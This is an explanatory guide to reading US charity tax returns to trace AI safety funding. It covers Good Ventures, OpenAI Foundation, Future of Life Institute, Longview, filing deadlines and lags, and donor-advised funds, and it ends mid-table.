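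Five other contractors received more than $50,000 each. The form asks only for their number, so their names and fees stay private.

### The investment schedules

The investment schedules show what the foundation owns, but not always in the same detail.

| Type of asset | Value at 30 June 2023 | Detail on the return |
|---|---|---|
| Company stock | $2,414.5 million | Each company by name |
| Other investments | $2,340.1 million | Categories only |
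| Government securities | $430.2 million | Federal, or state and local |
| Cash and savings | $382.2 million | Totals only |
| Corporate bonds | $295.1 million | Each issuer by name |

The stock schedule shows large holdings in companies that have gained from the growth of AI. The five biggest were Microsoft ($280.6 million), Nvidia ($278.3 million), the chipmaker TSMC ($226.4 million), Google's parent company Alphabet ($192.8 million) and ASML, which makes chipmaking machines ($135.3 million). Together they made up 46% of the stock and 19% of the foundation's total assets.

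The same schedule lists a few private companies. The foundation held $88.9 million in Impossible Foods, which makes meat substitutes, and $27.1 million in Sherlock Biosciences, a diagnostics company. Sherlock is also in the monitoring table, with a $17.5 million grant paid in 2019 and 2020. A foundation can therefore report a grant to a company in which it also holds shares.

The "other investments" are much harder to examine. They include $847.1 million in private equity, $438.0 million in private credit, $353.2 million in hedge funds and $173.3 million in venture capital. The return doesn't list the funds or the companies they invest in, so any of the funds could hold shares in an AI company.

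The capital gains in Part IV help explain how the stock portfolio changed. For tax purposes, the foundation gained $1.78 billion on publicly traded securities, while its accounts show a gain of $7.4 million on all sales. The accounts value donated stock at its market price on the day the foundation receives it, but the tax calculation uses what the donor originally paid.

The foundation held only $881.4 million in stock at the start of the year, so a gain that large must have come mainly from Moskovitz's gift. The foundation therefore seems to have sold much of the gift within two weeks and bought other investments. A contributor list shows what a foundation received, but the foundation may no longer own it at year-end.

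### The claim about Anthropic stock

In an "audit" posted on X in September 2026, kevinnbass (2026) claimed that most of Good Ventures' portfolio was stock in Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, and valued that stock at more than $7.7 billion. The post also argued that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, could not judge Anthropic independently because its funders depend on Anthropic's success.

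According to Forbes India, Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and the couple moved their stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025. The newest return on ProPublica's page is too old to confirm the transfer, because it covers the fiscal year that ended in June 2024, at least six months before the move.

Forbes India did not name the vehicle, which could be Good Ventures, a donor-advised fund or some other nonprofit. The post states that Moskovitz put the stock into Good Ventures, but it includes no document showing this and refers readers to a second post for the evidence.

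The stock schedule in the return for the year to June 2023 does not list Anthropic. Its absence is weak evidence either way, because the reported transfer had not yet happened. An indirect holding through a venture fund would also not be listed under Anthropic's name.

The available figures give some reason to doubt the word "majority". In mid-November 2025, Forbes India put the foundation's assets at about $10 billion and the Anthropic stake at an estimated $500 million. At those values, the stake would have been about 5% of the portfolio even if Good Ventures held all of it. If the stake then grew to $7.7 billion while the other assets stayed at about $9.5 billion, it would be 45% of the total. It would be a majority only if the other assets had fallen below $7.7 billion or the stake was worth more than the post claimed.

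This calculation is rough because both Forbes India figures are estimates and the foundation's other investments will have changed in value. It shows that a very large holding is possible, but also that the claim needs better evidence.

The post's growth figure also has a problem with its dates. kevinnbass dates the $500 million value to early 2025, but Forbes India gave that estimate for mid-November and used early 2025 only as the date of the transfer. If the post took the value from Forbes India, it misdated it.

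The return for the year to June 2025 is the first that could show the transfer. A reader should check two places:

- The contributor list, which should include any large gift of stock, with its value and the date the foundation received it. The description may be vague, as the 2023 gift was just "publicly traded securities".
- The investment schedules, which would name Anthropic if the foundation held the shares directly and listed them with its other company stock.

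If neither mentions Anthropic, the stake may be held by another organisation or included in one of the unnamed categories. If the return does name Anthropic, it will give the value at June 2025, which can't confirm a figure for September 2026. The following year's return will give values at June 2026, which is closer, but Good Ventures signed its 2023 return ten and a half months after the year ended. On the same timetable, the June 2026 return would not be ready until May 2027.

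No return on ProPublica's page therefore settles whether Good Ventures holds Anthropic stock, or how much.

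## Reading a public charity's return

A public charity's Form 990 gives more detail than Form 990-PF about the US organisations it funds, but much less about individuals, foreign groups and the charity's own donors. The grant lists are in lettered attachments called schedules. OpenAI Foundation, Future of Life Institute and Longview Philanthropy USA file Form 990 as 501(c)(3) organisations, which means they are public charities.

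Part IX of the form, which covers expenses, is the best place to start. Its first three lines divide grants by type of recipient, and each line leads to a different list.

| Line in Part IX | Recipients | Where the details are | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | US organisations and governments | Schedule I, Part II | The name of each recipient of more than $5,000 |
| 2 | Individuals in the US | Schedule I, Part III | The number of recipients and the total for each type of grant |
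| 3 | Foreign organisations, governments and individuals | Schedule F | Region, purpose and amount, without names |

A charity must complete the second list only if its grants to individuals total more than $5,000. These limits appear on the 2024 form, which OpenAI used for its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*.

### Grants to US organisations

Smaller grants count towards the total in Part IX, but the charity doesn't have to name the recipients. If it gave $5,000 each to 100 student groups, it would report $500,000 in grants and could leave every group off Schedule I. Form 990-PF has no such threshold, which is why Good Ventures' return includes scholarships as small as $1,000.

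The amount missing from Schedule I is line 1 of Part IX minus the Schedule I total. It is zero in the 2024 returns of OpenAI and Longview.

Each line of Schedule I gives the recipient's name, address, EIN and tax-code section, the amount of cash, the value of any other assistance, and the purpose. The EIN is the biggest improvement over Form 990-PF. Longview's return, as copied by Siviq, lists a grant to the "Horizon Institute for Public Services", while Good Ventures' return has "Public Service". A search by EIN (87-4657441) doesn't depend on how the name is spelled. It is also unaffected by address errors, such as OpenAI's entry for Washington University in St. Louis, which gives the city as "Missouri".

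Unlike a private foundation's list, Schedule I has no section for grants approved for future payment. OpenAI gave the Center for AI Safety $333,333 in 2024, which looks like a third of a $1 million award, but nothing in the return confirms this. The return's balance sheet shows no grants payable, so OpenAI had either already paid any other instalments or not yet firmly promised them.

Schedule I also lacks the monitoring table that a private foundation completes when it funds a company. OpenAI gave $500,000 to Turnio PBC, which it marks "NC", for work on language models in education, health and economics. In the return, OpenAI describes its monitoring only in general terms, writing that it "may" require a written agreement or periodic reports.

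### Grants to individuals and foreign groups

On Form 990-PF, a private foundation names every individual who receives a grant. For grants to individuals, a public charity reports only the type of grant, the number of recipients and the total on Schedule I. If a public charity had made the grants in Good Ventures' AI Fellows Program, the 25 lines would be a single line, and readers would have no names to use to look up what the fellows studied.

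Schedule F leaves out the names of foreign organisations too. Longview, which also advises donors on their giving, reported eight grants in 2024:

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | AI governance in Europe | $219,000 |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | General support | $116,285 |
| Players Philanthropy Fund | AI governance in Europe | $51,000 |
| Pacific Forum International | US–China dialogue | $50,000 |
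| AI Objectives Institute | AI governance in Europe | $18,843 |
| Unnamed, in Europe | General support | $504,714 |
| Unnamed, in Europe | General support | $262,000 |
| Unnamed, in Europe | General support | $126,000 |

The three unnamed recipients received $892,714, about two-thirds of the total. Their purpose lines don't show whether the grants were for AI safety, because Longview also works on nuclear weapons and any of the grants could be for that. A private foundation would have had to name all three recipients.

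A reader can sometimes identify a foreign recipient by finding the same amount in the recipient's accounts or on the funder's website. The raw data is also worth checking, because Siviq's main grant table shows only Longview's five US grants. The three European ones are in an appendix at the bottom of the page.

The region on Schedule F shows where the recipient is located, not where the work takes place. Longview gave $288,843 to three organisations with US addresses for work on AI governance in Europe, so adding up the European grants on its Schedule F would give the wrong figure for its European work.

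Some policy spending doesn't appear as a grant. Longview reported $55,880 on Schedule C, which covers lobbying. This included talks with four congressional staffers about AI policy groups, as well as grant investigations and donor outreach for a report on AI policy advocacy.

### OpenAI's 2024 grants

OpenAI Foundation (EIN 81-0861541) is a nonprofit that was called OpenAI Inc until October 2025. Its 2024 return has the new name because OpenAI signed it in November 2025. The foundation paid $7,610,333 in grants in 2024, all to US organisations, up from $2,641,712 the year before.

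| Purpose on the return | Lines | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment research grants | 14 | $4,927,000 | 65% |
| AI Safety Fund | 1 | $1,000,000 | 13% |
| Research to ensure AI safety | 1 | $333,333 | 4% |
| Education, farming, economic opportunity and other work | 6 | $1,350,000 | 18% |

"Superalignment" is OpenAI's name for the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. With the superalignment grants included, about $6.3 million went to AI safety. Searching for "AI safety" would find only $1.3 million of it. Searching for "alignment" would find the other lines only if the search tool matches parts of words.

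The superalignment grants went to 12 universities and institutes and to EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group. Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley received the most, $950,000 each. The return doesn't list the researchers or their projects.

OpenAI listed the University of Michigan on two lines of Schedule I, for $102,000 and $170,000. It counted both lines when it reported grants to 21 charities and government bodies, so the real number is 20. The totals at the end of Schedule I can therefore overstate the number of recipients.

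### Related organisations

The $7.6 million doesn't include the OpenAI company's spending on safety research, because the nonprofit is separate from the companies it controls and its return covers only its own money. The return's description of the year's achievements can give a different impression because it mixes the grants with the companies' work, including the video model Sora and a method for training models on written safety rules.

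On Schedule R, a filer lists its related organisations, mainly those it controls or that are under the same control. OpenAI listed 13, including OpenAI Global LLC and subsidiaries in Ireland, Japan and Singapore. The filer also answers questions about its transactions with them. OpenAI answered "No" to making or receiving gifts, but "Yes" to sharing facilities and to receiving services and reimbursements.

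Schedule R doesn't always show what a related organisation is worth. OpenAI's nonprofit reported total assets of $14.7 million but left the columns for its share of its related companies' income and assets blank. In a note, it described a small investment in the companies and a right to any profits above the limits set for investors and employees. A reader can therefore tell almost nothing from the return about how much money the nonprofit might later have for grants.

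### Who must list contributors

Schedule B lists large contributors. A charity normally has to include anyone who gave at least $5,000 during the year. A 501(c)(3) organisation with broad public support can usually list only those who gave at least $5,000 or 2% of the year's contributions, whichever is larger. For Longview in 2024, the threshold was about $200,000. OpenAI didn't have to attach the schedule because it received only $4,433 in contributions.

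Completing Schedule B doesn't make the names public:

| Filer | Does the IRS get the names? | Does the public see them? |
|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Yes | Yes |
| 501(c)(3) public charity | Yes | No |
| 501(c)(4) organisation | No | No |

For public charities, the law keeps contributors' names and addresses private but generally lets the public see the amounts they gave. The IRS's bulk data is more restrictive. In the copy of Longview's return on Siviq, every contributor field, including the amount, contains the word "RESTRICTED". A copy requested from the charity may show more.

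### What Schedule A reveals about donors

Schedule A can help fill the gap. Most charities use it to show that they have broad public support. One line totals the amount by which each private donor's gifts exceed 2% of the charity's total support. The calculation covers up to five years and leaves out gifts from governments and publicly supported charities.

Longview's 2024 return was the first with any income, so its figures are easy to work through:

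1. Total support was $10,007,719, and 2% of that is $200,154.
2. The amount above the limit was $99,846.
3. Adding the two gives $300,000.

One private donor therefore almost certainly gave $300,000, and no other gave more than $200,154. Two donors above the limit would have had to give $500,155 between them, which is a much less likely total.

That leaves $9.7 million. It would have taken at least 49 smaller private donors to give that much, so most of it probably came from other public charities. These include the sponsors of donor-advised funds, so a few wealthy people could still have supplied the money.

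The same method rules out a single person, company or private foundation as the source of OpenAI's $5.0 million in contributions in 2023. Schedule A shows no gifts above the limit, which was $177,377 over five years.

### The 2020 rule for 501(c)(4) organisations

Until 2018, 501(c)(4) organisations had to give the IRS the names of their large donors, although the public couldn't see them. The IRS dropped the requirement that year without public consultation, and a federal court in Montana overturned the change in 2019. The Treasury then consulted the public and issued a final rule in May 2020 that dropped the requirement again.

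A 501(c)(4) organisation must still report the amount of each large contribution and keep the donors' names in its own records. The IRS can ask for the names in an audit.

The Treasury argued that the IRS didn't need donors' names for routine tax work, partly because gifts to these organisations are usually not deductible. It also argued that collecting the names created paperwork and a risk of leaks. Critics, including Montana and New Jersey, objected that authorities would find it harder to detect abuse, such as illegal foreign money in elections.

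### *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*

The Supreme Court considered a similar question about charities in 2021. California required charities that raised money in the state to file their full Schedule B with it, including donors' names, and promised to keep the lists confidential. Two conservative charities, Americans for Prosperity Foundation and the Thomas More Law Center, refused and sued.

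The Court ruled for them by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that forcing a group to identify its supporters can discourage people from joining or giving. A state must therefore have an important reason for the demand and must tailor it narrowly. California collected lists from tens of thousands of charities every year but rarely used them to detect fraud, and it could have asked for a list when it had a reason to investigate. It had also accidentally posted nearly 2,000 confidential lists on its website.

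Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that most donors face no threat from a confidential report to a regulator. She would have exempted only charities that could show their own donors were likely to suffer reprisals. She also warned that the ruling put other disclosure laws at risk.

Both sides' arguments apply to AI safety. An employee of an AI company who donates to a charity that criticizes the company has reason to stay anonymous. But readers of an AI policy report or model evaluation need to know whether an AI company paid for it. Schedule B's privacy rules treat a large gift from a company the same as a small one from an employee, even though the case for disclosing the company's gift is much stronger.

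The ruling did not change what a reader can find on a federal return.

### Future of Life Institute's 2021 gift

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave Future of Life Institute $665.8 million in cryptocurrency in 2021, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute*. The totals on ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page clearly show the size of the gift.

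| Year | Contributions | Loss on asset sales | Expenses | Total assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.5 million | None | $0.5 million | $2.4 million |
| 2021 | $670.5 million | $123.6 million | $16.1 million | $537.2 million |
| 2022 | $0.02 million | $90.0 million | $379.0 million | $11.8 million |
| 2023 | $4.9 million | $0.3 million | $16.3 million | $1.8 million |
| 2024 | $21.1 million | None | $17.4 million | $6.3 million |

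The institute's total revenue for 2021 was $549.5 million, less than the value of Buterin's gift. A charity records a donated asset at its value on the day it arrives. If the charity later sells the asset for less, the loss reduces total revenue. Contributions are therefore a better measure of a gift's size than total revenue.

The institute lost $213.6 million on asset sales in 2021 and 2022, nearly a third of the value of Buterin's gift. Its net assets fell by about another $60 million, probably because assets it had not sold lost value. The reason is not in ProPublica's summary, but Part XI of the full return, which reconciles net assets from one year to the next, would show whether this explanation is right.

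Spending accounts for most of the rest. In a financial statement posted on the German parliament's lobby register, Future of Life Institute reported $372,709,520 in grants to charitable organisations in 2022, or 98% of its expenses that year.

### The two transfers in 2022

Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* page describes a $162,587,667 grant to establish the Lightcone Foundation. It gives 2025 as the date of both this grant and a $25.0 million grant to Future of Life Foundation, but the two recipients' returns show that they received the money in 2022.

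The Lightcone Foundation (EIN 92-0636259) formed in 2022. On its first return, which Siviq has copied, it reported $162,587,667 in contributions from related organisations, the same amount as on Kindora's page. About $112.6 million of this was publicly traded securities. The public copy does not name the donor, but it describes Future of Life Institute as a related organisation.

Cause IQ, a site that collects data on nonprofits, lists $25,025,000 in contributions to Future of Life Foundation (EIN 88-0926067) in 2022. The IRS received the foundation's return for that year in November 2023, so the money can't be from 2025. This confirms the date and the approximate amount but not the donor. The best source for the donor's identity is Schedule I of the institute's 2022 return.

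The institute's assets also make Kindora's date implausible. Its accounts show assets of $6.3 million at the end of 2024 and $5.7 million a year later (Future of Life Institute, 2026). To make a $162.6 million grant in 2025, it would have had to receive almost all of the money that same year.

Kindora's dates seemed to be about one year late for Good Ventures, but here they are three years late, so subtracting a year from every date would not correct them all.

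The two transfers account for about half of the institute's 2022 grants:

| Recipient | Amount | Share of 2022 grants |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Foundation | $162.6 million | 44% |
| Future of Life Foundation | $25.0 million | 7% |
| Other recipients | About $185 million | 50% |

Schedule I should name the others, apart from any outside the US.

### What the Lightcone Foundation did with the money

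The Lightcone Foundation's four directors in 2022 were Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Mihaela Chita-Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, all of whom were also on the institute's board. The foundation is separate from Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs the online forum LessWrong.

A charity that gets nearly all its money from one source would often be a private foundation. The Lightcone Foundation avoids that status because it is a "supporting organisation", a charity that exists to support another public charity, in this case Future of Life Foundation. It therefore files Form 990, and the public can't see its donors' names or its list of individual shareholdings.

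The foundation made one grant in 2022, paying $10 million to Silicon Valley Community Foundation to set up a donor-advised fund. Schedule I lists this recipient, but Schedule A lists the same $10 million as support for Future of Life Foundation, so a reader who checks only Schedule A could think that organisation received the money.

After that payment and a $5.6 million fall in the value of its investments, the Lightcone Foundation had $147.7 million left at the end of 2022. Most of the money the institute transferred had therefore not yet reached any outside group. Adding the $162.6 million to the $10 million would count some of the money twice, and neither figure is a good measure of support for AI safety research that year.

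The institute has other links with Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Its 2024 return lists a grant to the community foundation for "sponsored projects", according to Siviq, and InfluenceWatch names the community foundation among the institute's funders. These payments may be unrelated, since the community foundation handles money for many donors.

### What the institute published

The statement in the German register gives Future of Life Institute's 2022 grants as a single figure, and the institute's *2024 FLI Audited Financials* reports $7,262,618 in grants for 2024. Neither figure shows who received the money, so a reader still needs the tax return for that.

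The institute's description of its 2023 income is harder to match with its return. InfluenceWatch, a site run by the conservative Capital Research Center, reports that the institute put this income at $624,714, including $600,000 from one person. The return shows contributions of $4,874,714, exactly $4,250,000 more.

Such a round difference suggests that the institute left out one or more large transfers. They may have come from a related organisation, because the institute also said that Buterin's gift covered the rest of its deficit and that most of the gift had become an endowment. Line 1d of Part VIII on the 2023 return gives the total received from related organisations, which would help settle this. The same line on the 2024 return would show whether they also supplied much of that year's $21.1 million.

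Some costs also moved between the organisations. The institute paid Tegmark $466,421 in 2022, according to ProPublica. In 2024 it paid him nothing, while related organisations paid him $457,840. Comparing the institute's spending over time therefore requires the whole group's returns.

### Public First Action

Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) organisation that campaigns for AI safeguards. It also funds three super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on campaign advertising but must disclose their donors. In April 2026, Public First Action's only publicly disclosed donor was the AI company Anthropic, which gave $20 million, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*.

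Anthropic specified that its money could not be used to influence federal elections. Transformer therefore concluded that at least $5.5 million that Public First Action had passed to the super PACs came from other, undisclosed donors. That conclusion holds if Public First Action kept to the restriction. Even so, Anthropic's gift may have freed up money for the super PACs by paying for the organisation's other work.

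Six people gave directly to the super PACs, so their names are public. The largest of these donors was Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, who gave $500,000. He told Transformer that using a 501(c)(4) organisation in this way "seems pretty standard".

The practice extends beyond supporters of AI safety. Leading the Future, a rival super PAC backed by the investment firm a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, discloses its donors, but it also funds Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) organisation that does not have to name its other donors.

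Public First Action's tax return should show more about where its money went than about where it came from. On Schedule C, filers list the name and EIN of each political organisation they paid, and the amount. Schedule B should give the size of each large contribution, but not the contributor's name.

A reader may still find a donor by searching other organisations' returns. A private foundation that gave to Public First Action would have to list the grant, as would a public charity that gave more than $5,000. Anthropic doesn't file such a return, so its gift might have stayed unknown if neither side had disclosed it.

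## Working out when a grant was made and when it becomes visible

Most grant lists on tax returns have no dates, so a reader can tell only which fiscal year a payment fell in. The return usually comes out long after that year ends. The filing lag, which is the time between a grant's payment and the publication of the return that records it, can be about two years for a large foundation.

### Deadlines and extensions

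Forms 990, 990-EZ and 990-PF are due by the 15th day of the fifth month after an organisation's fiscal year ends, according to the IRS's *Annual exempt organization return*. An organisation that files Form 8868 by that deadline automatically gets six more months. The IRS's *Topics for tax-exempt organizations ahead of May 15* (2026) gives the same deadline and also describes the automatic extension.

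If a deadline falls on a weekend or holiday, the IRS accepts the return on the next business day. The IRS's *Exempt Organization Return Due Dates* lists the dates for every possible year end, including these:

| Fiscal year ends | First deadline | Deadline with extension |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2022 | 15 May 2023 | 15 November 2023 |
| 30 June 2023 | 15 November 2023 | 15 May 2024 |
| 31 July 2023 | 15 December 2023 | 17 June 2024 |
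| 30 September 2023 | 15 February 2024 | 15 August 2024 |

The IRS counts all four as returns for tax year 2022, because it goes by the year in which the fiscal year began. A return with "2022" at the top can therefore include grants from as late as November 2023.

Good Ventures used the extension for its year to June 2023 and signed the return on 15 May 2024, the last day allowed. It paid $15.5 million in tax with its extension request because, as the IRS explains, an extension doesn't postpone the deadline for paying. This payment has its own line in Part V of Form 990-PF, so an amount there is a quick way to spot an extension. A blank line doesn't rule one out, since a foundation that owes no more tax can also request an extension.

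Other filers also seem to use most of the time available. OpenAI signed its 2024 return in November 2025, and the IRS received Future of Life Foundation's 2022 return in November 2023, both in the month of the extended deadline. Three returns are too few to establish a pattern, but it is safer to plan around the extended deadline.

### The lag formula

The filing lag has three parts:

Filing lag = time from payment to year end + time from year end to filing + time from filing to release

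| Part | Shortest case | Longest case |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to year end | 0 months | 12 months |
| Year end to filing | 4.5 months | 10.5 months |
| Filing to release | About 2 months | About 2 months |
| Total | About 6.5 months | About 24.5 months |

The lag is shortest for a grant paid on the last day of the fiscal year by an organisation that files at the first deadline, and longest for one paid on the first day by an organisation that files at the extended deadline. If payments are spread evenly over the year and the organisation uses the full extension, the lag averages about 18.5 months.

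The two-month figure for release is an estimate based on how far behind the IRS's monthly archives were in July 2026. Search sites then have to load the return. ProPublica says it updates its documents "regularly" but gives no schedule.

Either total can be wrong for a particular return, because the lag depends on how early or late the organisation files. The IRS may also be slow to release a document, as it was with Open Philanthropy's 2020 return.

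For Good Ventures' year to June 2023, the formula gives these results:

| Payment date | Time until the return was signed | Estimated time until release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2022 | 22.5 months | 24.5 months |
| 5 January 2023 | 16 months | 18 months |
| 30 June 2023 | 10.5 months | 12.5 months |

The middle row is a real payment, the second half of the $5.5 million grant to Metaculus. The other two rows show the first and last days of the fiscal year.

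Grants paid one day apart can become public a year apart if they fall on different annual returns. Good Ventures would report a grant paid on 1 July 2023 one return later than a grant paid the day before, and it could file that later return as late as 15 May 2025.

### Award, commitment and payment dates

A grant can have several dates, and sources often give one without explaining which it is:

- The award date is when the funder decides to make the grant.
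- The commitment date is when the funder makes a firm promise to pay.
- The payment date is when it sends the money. A grant in instalments has several payment dates.

The first two are often close together, but payment can come years later. A public announcement may come at any point and doesn't show that the recipient has received any of the grant yet.

On a private foundation's return, the list of grants paid uses payment dates. The table of grants that the foundation must monitor seems to use them too, although its column is headed "grant date". Seven of the 35 grants in Good Ventures' table also have payment dates, and all seven grant dates match the date of the first payment. The foundation presumably decided on those grants earlier. Its date for the Modulo Research grant, 22 November 2022, is therefore probably when it paid Modulo, and the award date is unknown.

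The "grant amount" column has a similar problem. For nine of the grants, it gives only the amount paid during the year and leaves out money listed for future payment. Modulo's entry is $257,049, but the foundation had approved another $188,556 for the same purpose, so the full award was probably $445,605. This also explains how Food Frontier Institute could report spending $399,656 of a grant listed as $250,000. The foundation had approved a second $250,000, which the institute had probably received by the time it reported.

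For most AI safety grants, which aren't in the monitoring table, a reader can only narrow the payment date down. Some clues are:

- The fiscal year of the return, which gives a window of 12 months.
- The list of grants approved for future payment. If an instalment is on that list, the foundation had not paid it by the end of the year.
- The recipient's fiscal year. If Good Ventures lists a one-off grant in its year to June 2023 and the recipient reports the income in calendar year 2022, the payment probably fell between July and December 2022.
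- An announcement, which usually gives a latest possible award date.

The clue from the recipient's year is unreliable for grants in instalments, because the recipient may report the income before it receives the cash.

Good Ventures' fiscal year also makes it impossible to work out its exact grant total for a calendar year. Grants from 2023, for example, are split between two returns, and most lines on each have no dates. Comparing funders over their own fiscal years, with the dates stated, is better than estimating how much of each return's total belongs to a given calendar year.

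### How accounting changes the year

Organisations that keep their accounts on a cash basis record a grant when the money moves, while those that use an accrual basis record it when the funder makes a firm promise, even if the funder will pay over several years.

Under US accrual accounting rules, the funder records an unconditional grant as an expense, and the recipient records it as income, as soon as it is promised. If the recipient must first meet a condition, such as reaching a research milestone, both record the grant only once the condition is met.

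Good Ventures' $2 million grant to RAND, of which it paid $666,667 in the year to June 2023, shows the effect. Suppose the promise was unconditional and the foundation paid the rest in two equal yearly instalments:

| Year to June | Good Ventures' accounts | Its list of grants paid | RAND's income on an accrual basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2,000,000 | $666,667 | $2,000,000 |
| 2024 | $0 | $666,667 | $0 |
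| 2025 | $0 | $666,666 | $0 |

In practice the accounting figures would be slightly lower at first, because accountants discount money due in later years. The table also assumes that RAND has the same fiscal year.

All three columns have the same total, but a reader who compared only the 2024 figures would find a payment with no matching income, even though both returns may be correct. Comparing figures for the full period of the grant is safer.

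Different fiscal years can cause a mismatch even when the funder and the charity record a payment on the same day. If Good Ventures pays a charity that uses calendar years in March 2023, Good Ventures reports the grant on a 2022 form and the charity reports the income on a 2023 form.

Private foundations must list their grants on Form 990-PF on a cash basis, but public charities normally use their own accounting method for the grants they list on Schedule I. A charity that uses accrual accounting may therefore list the whole of a three-year grant in the first year. A box on Form 990 shows which method the charity used, so readers can check it before treating a Schedule I amount as a payment.

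The choice between accounting and cash figures can also change the apparent trend in a funder's giving. ProPublica's page has both for Good Ventures:

| Year to June | Total expenses in the accounts | Cash spent on charitable purposes | Liabilities at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $26.1 million | $18.0 million | $5.0 million |
| 2017 | $104.0 million | $76.6 million | $30.2 million |
| 2018 | $36.0 million | $39.3 million | $18.5 million |

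Expenses fell by about two-thirds in 2018, but cash spending fell by only about half. The change in liabilities suggests that the foundation made large promises in 2017 and paid some of them the next year. The expenses also include investment costs and taxes, so the comparison is only approximate.

### The $160 million grant to Resolution

In July 2026, the new AI alignment research nonprofit Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it his organisation's biggest grant yet for technical AI safety, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

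Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the money into a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. The announcement doesn't give the confirmation date, a payment schedule or the name of the paying entity.

Good Ventures is the most likely payer because it has funded Coefficient Giving's recommendations for years. Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell (GiveWell, 2017). But another of Coefficient Giving's paying entities could have paid some or all of the grant.

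If Good Ventures is the payer, the deadline depends on whether the commitment and the first payment were each made by 30 June 2026 or later. Pirate Wires dates Resolution's founding to June and the announcement to the week of 10 July, so each could fall in either fiscal year. The first payment seems more likely to have come in July or later because the organisation was so new.

| Event | Return that should show it | Latest filing date |
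|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures commits or pays by 30 June 2026 | Good Ventures, year to June 2026 | 17 May 2027 |
| Good Ventures first pays between July 2026 and June 2027 | Good Ventures, year to June 2027 | 15 May 2028 |
| Another US charity with a calendar year pays in 2026 | That charity, 2026 | 15 November 2027 |
| Resolution records the income in 2026 and uses a calendar year | Resolution, 2026 | 15 November 2027 |

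These dates follow from the filing rules and assume that each organisation gets an extension. The first would be 15 May 2027, but that is a Saturday. If release takes two months, a payment Good Ventures made in July 2026 might not appear on search sites until July 2028.

The return for the year to June 2026 is worth checking even if Good Ventures had paid nothing by then. If it had already made a firm promise, the grant should be on the list of grants approved for future payment. The $108 million should be easy to spot because it is about six times the largest AI-related payment on the 2023 return, and even one of several instalments could stand out.

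No return is likely to show $160 million as a single amount. If the $108 million is unconditional, Good Ventures would record all of it in its accounts when it commits, but its return would list only what it pays each year. Good Ventures would record the $52 million in its accounts as Resolution meets the conditions. If Resolution hires more slowly than planned, some of that money may never appear.

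Resolution's return could come out about six months before the payer's. The public version normally wouldn't name the donor, but Resolution describes Coefficient Giving as its only initial funder, so its total contributions would be close to the grant amount. Under accrual accounting, its 2026 return could show the full $108 million as income even if it had received much less in cash.

The recipient may have a different name on these returns. *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* explains that the organisation launched as Sequent and became Resolution two weeks later, after it discovered a startup with the same name. A search should include both names, and any match for "Sequent" needs checking because the startup kept that name. If Resolution did not yet have charity status when the money arrived, the returns might instead list a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives money for such a project.

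### The newest returns in late 2026

Readers can also use the filing rules to work out how recent the latest return should be. The table lists the year of the newest return found for five organisations that fund or work on AI safety, and the deadline for each one's next return.

| Organisation | Newest year found | Next year due | Extended deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures Foundation | July 2023 to June 2024 | July 2024 to June 2025 | 15 May 2026 |
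| Open Philanthropy (EIN 81-0737472) | 2024 | 2025 | 16 November 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 2024 | 2025 | 16 November 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute | 2024 | 2025 | 16 November 2026 |
| Longview Philanthropy USA | 2024 | 2025 | 16 November 2026 |

The entry for Good Ventures comes from ProPublica's page as of January 2026, four months before the next filing deadline. The return for the year to June 2025 should therefore be available now. The best place to look for it is in the IRS's archives for May 2026 onwards.

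The other four organisations can still file their 2025 returns on time in November 2026. Some may have filed in May, so it is worth checking, but many of these returns may not reach search sites until early 2027. A grant that OpenAI Foundation paid in January 2025 could still be missing from every public return in October 2026, 21 months later.

Grants paid in 2026 are even less likely to be visible. Good Ventures' return for the first half of the year may not appear until May 2027, and calendar-year filers' returns may not appear until November 2027. For now, announcements and grant databases are the main sources for those grants.

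## Grants paid from donor-advised funds

Some grants are hard to trace even when every return is public, because the donor used a donor-advised fund (DAF). A DAF is an account at a public charity, called the sponsoring organisation or sponsor, from which the donor recommends grants. The sponsor pays the grants and lists the recipients on its own return, but it doesn't list who recommended each grant. Readers of the return therefore usually can't identify the donor unless the donor or the recipient has published information about the grant.

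### From gift to grant

Suppose an employee of an AI company wants to use $1 million of shares to support AI safety research. A gift through a DAF has five steps:

1. The employee gives the shares to a sponsor, which credits an account that the employee can advise.
2. The employee can deduct the gift from that year's taxable income, within the usual limits.
3. The sponsor becomes the legal owner. It can sell the shares and invest the proceeds, and the employee can't take the money back.
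4. The employee recommends a grant, perhaps years later. The sponsor may refuse, but it normally agrees if the recipient is an eligible charity.
5. The sponsor pays the grant and includes it on its return for that year.

Unlike private foundations, DAFs have no minimum payout under federal law, so money can build up in them quickly. Founders Pledge, which runs DAFs for entrepreneurs, received $142.8 million in contributions in 2024 and had total expenses of $34.6 million, according to ProPublica's *Founders Pledge Inc*.

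An account counts as a donor-advised fund (DAF) only if the sponsor owns it, identifies it with particular donors' contributions, and lets those donors or their appointees advise on it. A charity's own themed fund, where staff choose the grants without donors' advice, is normally not a DAF. Founders Pledge has both kinds of fund, so a grant listed on its tax return didn't necessarily come from a DAF.

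### What the sponsor's return shows

Sponsors file Form 990. Three of its schedules matter here:

| Schedule | What the public sees | What is missing |
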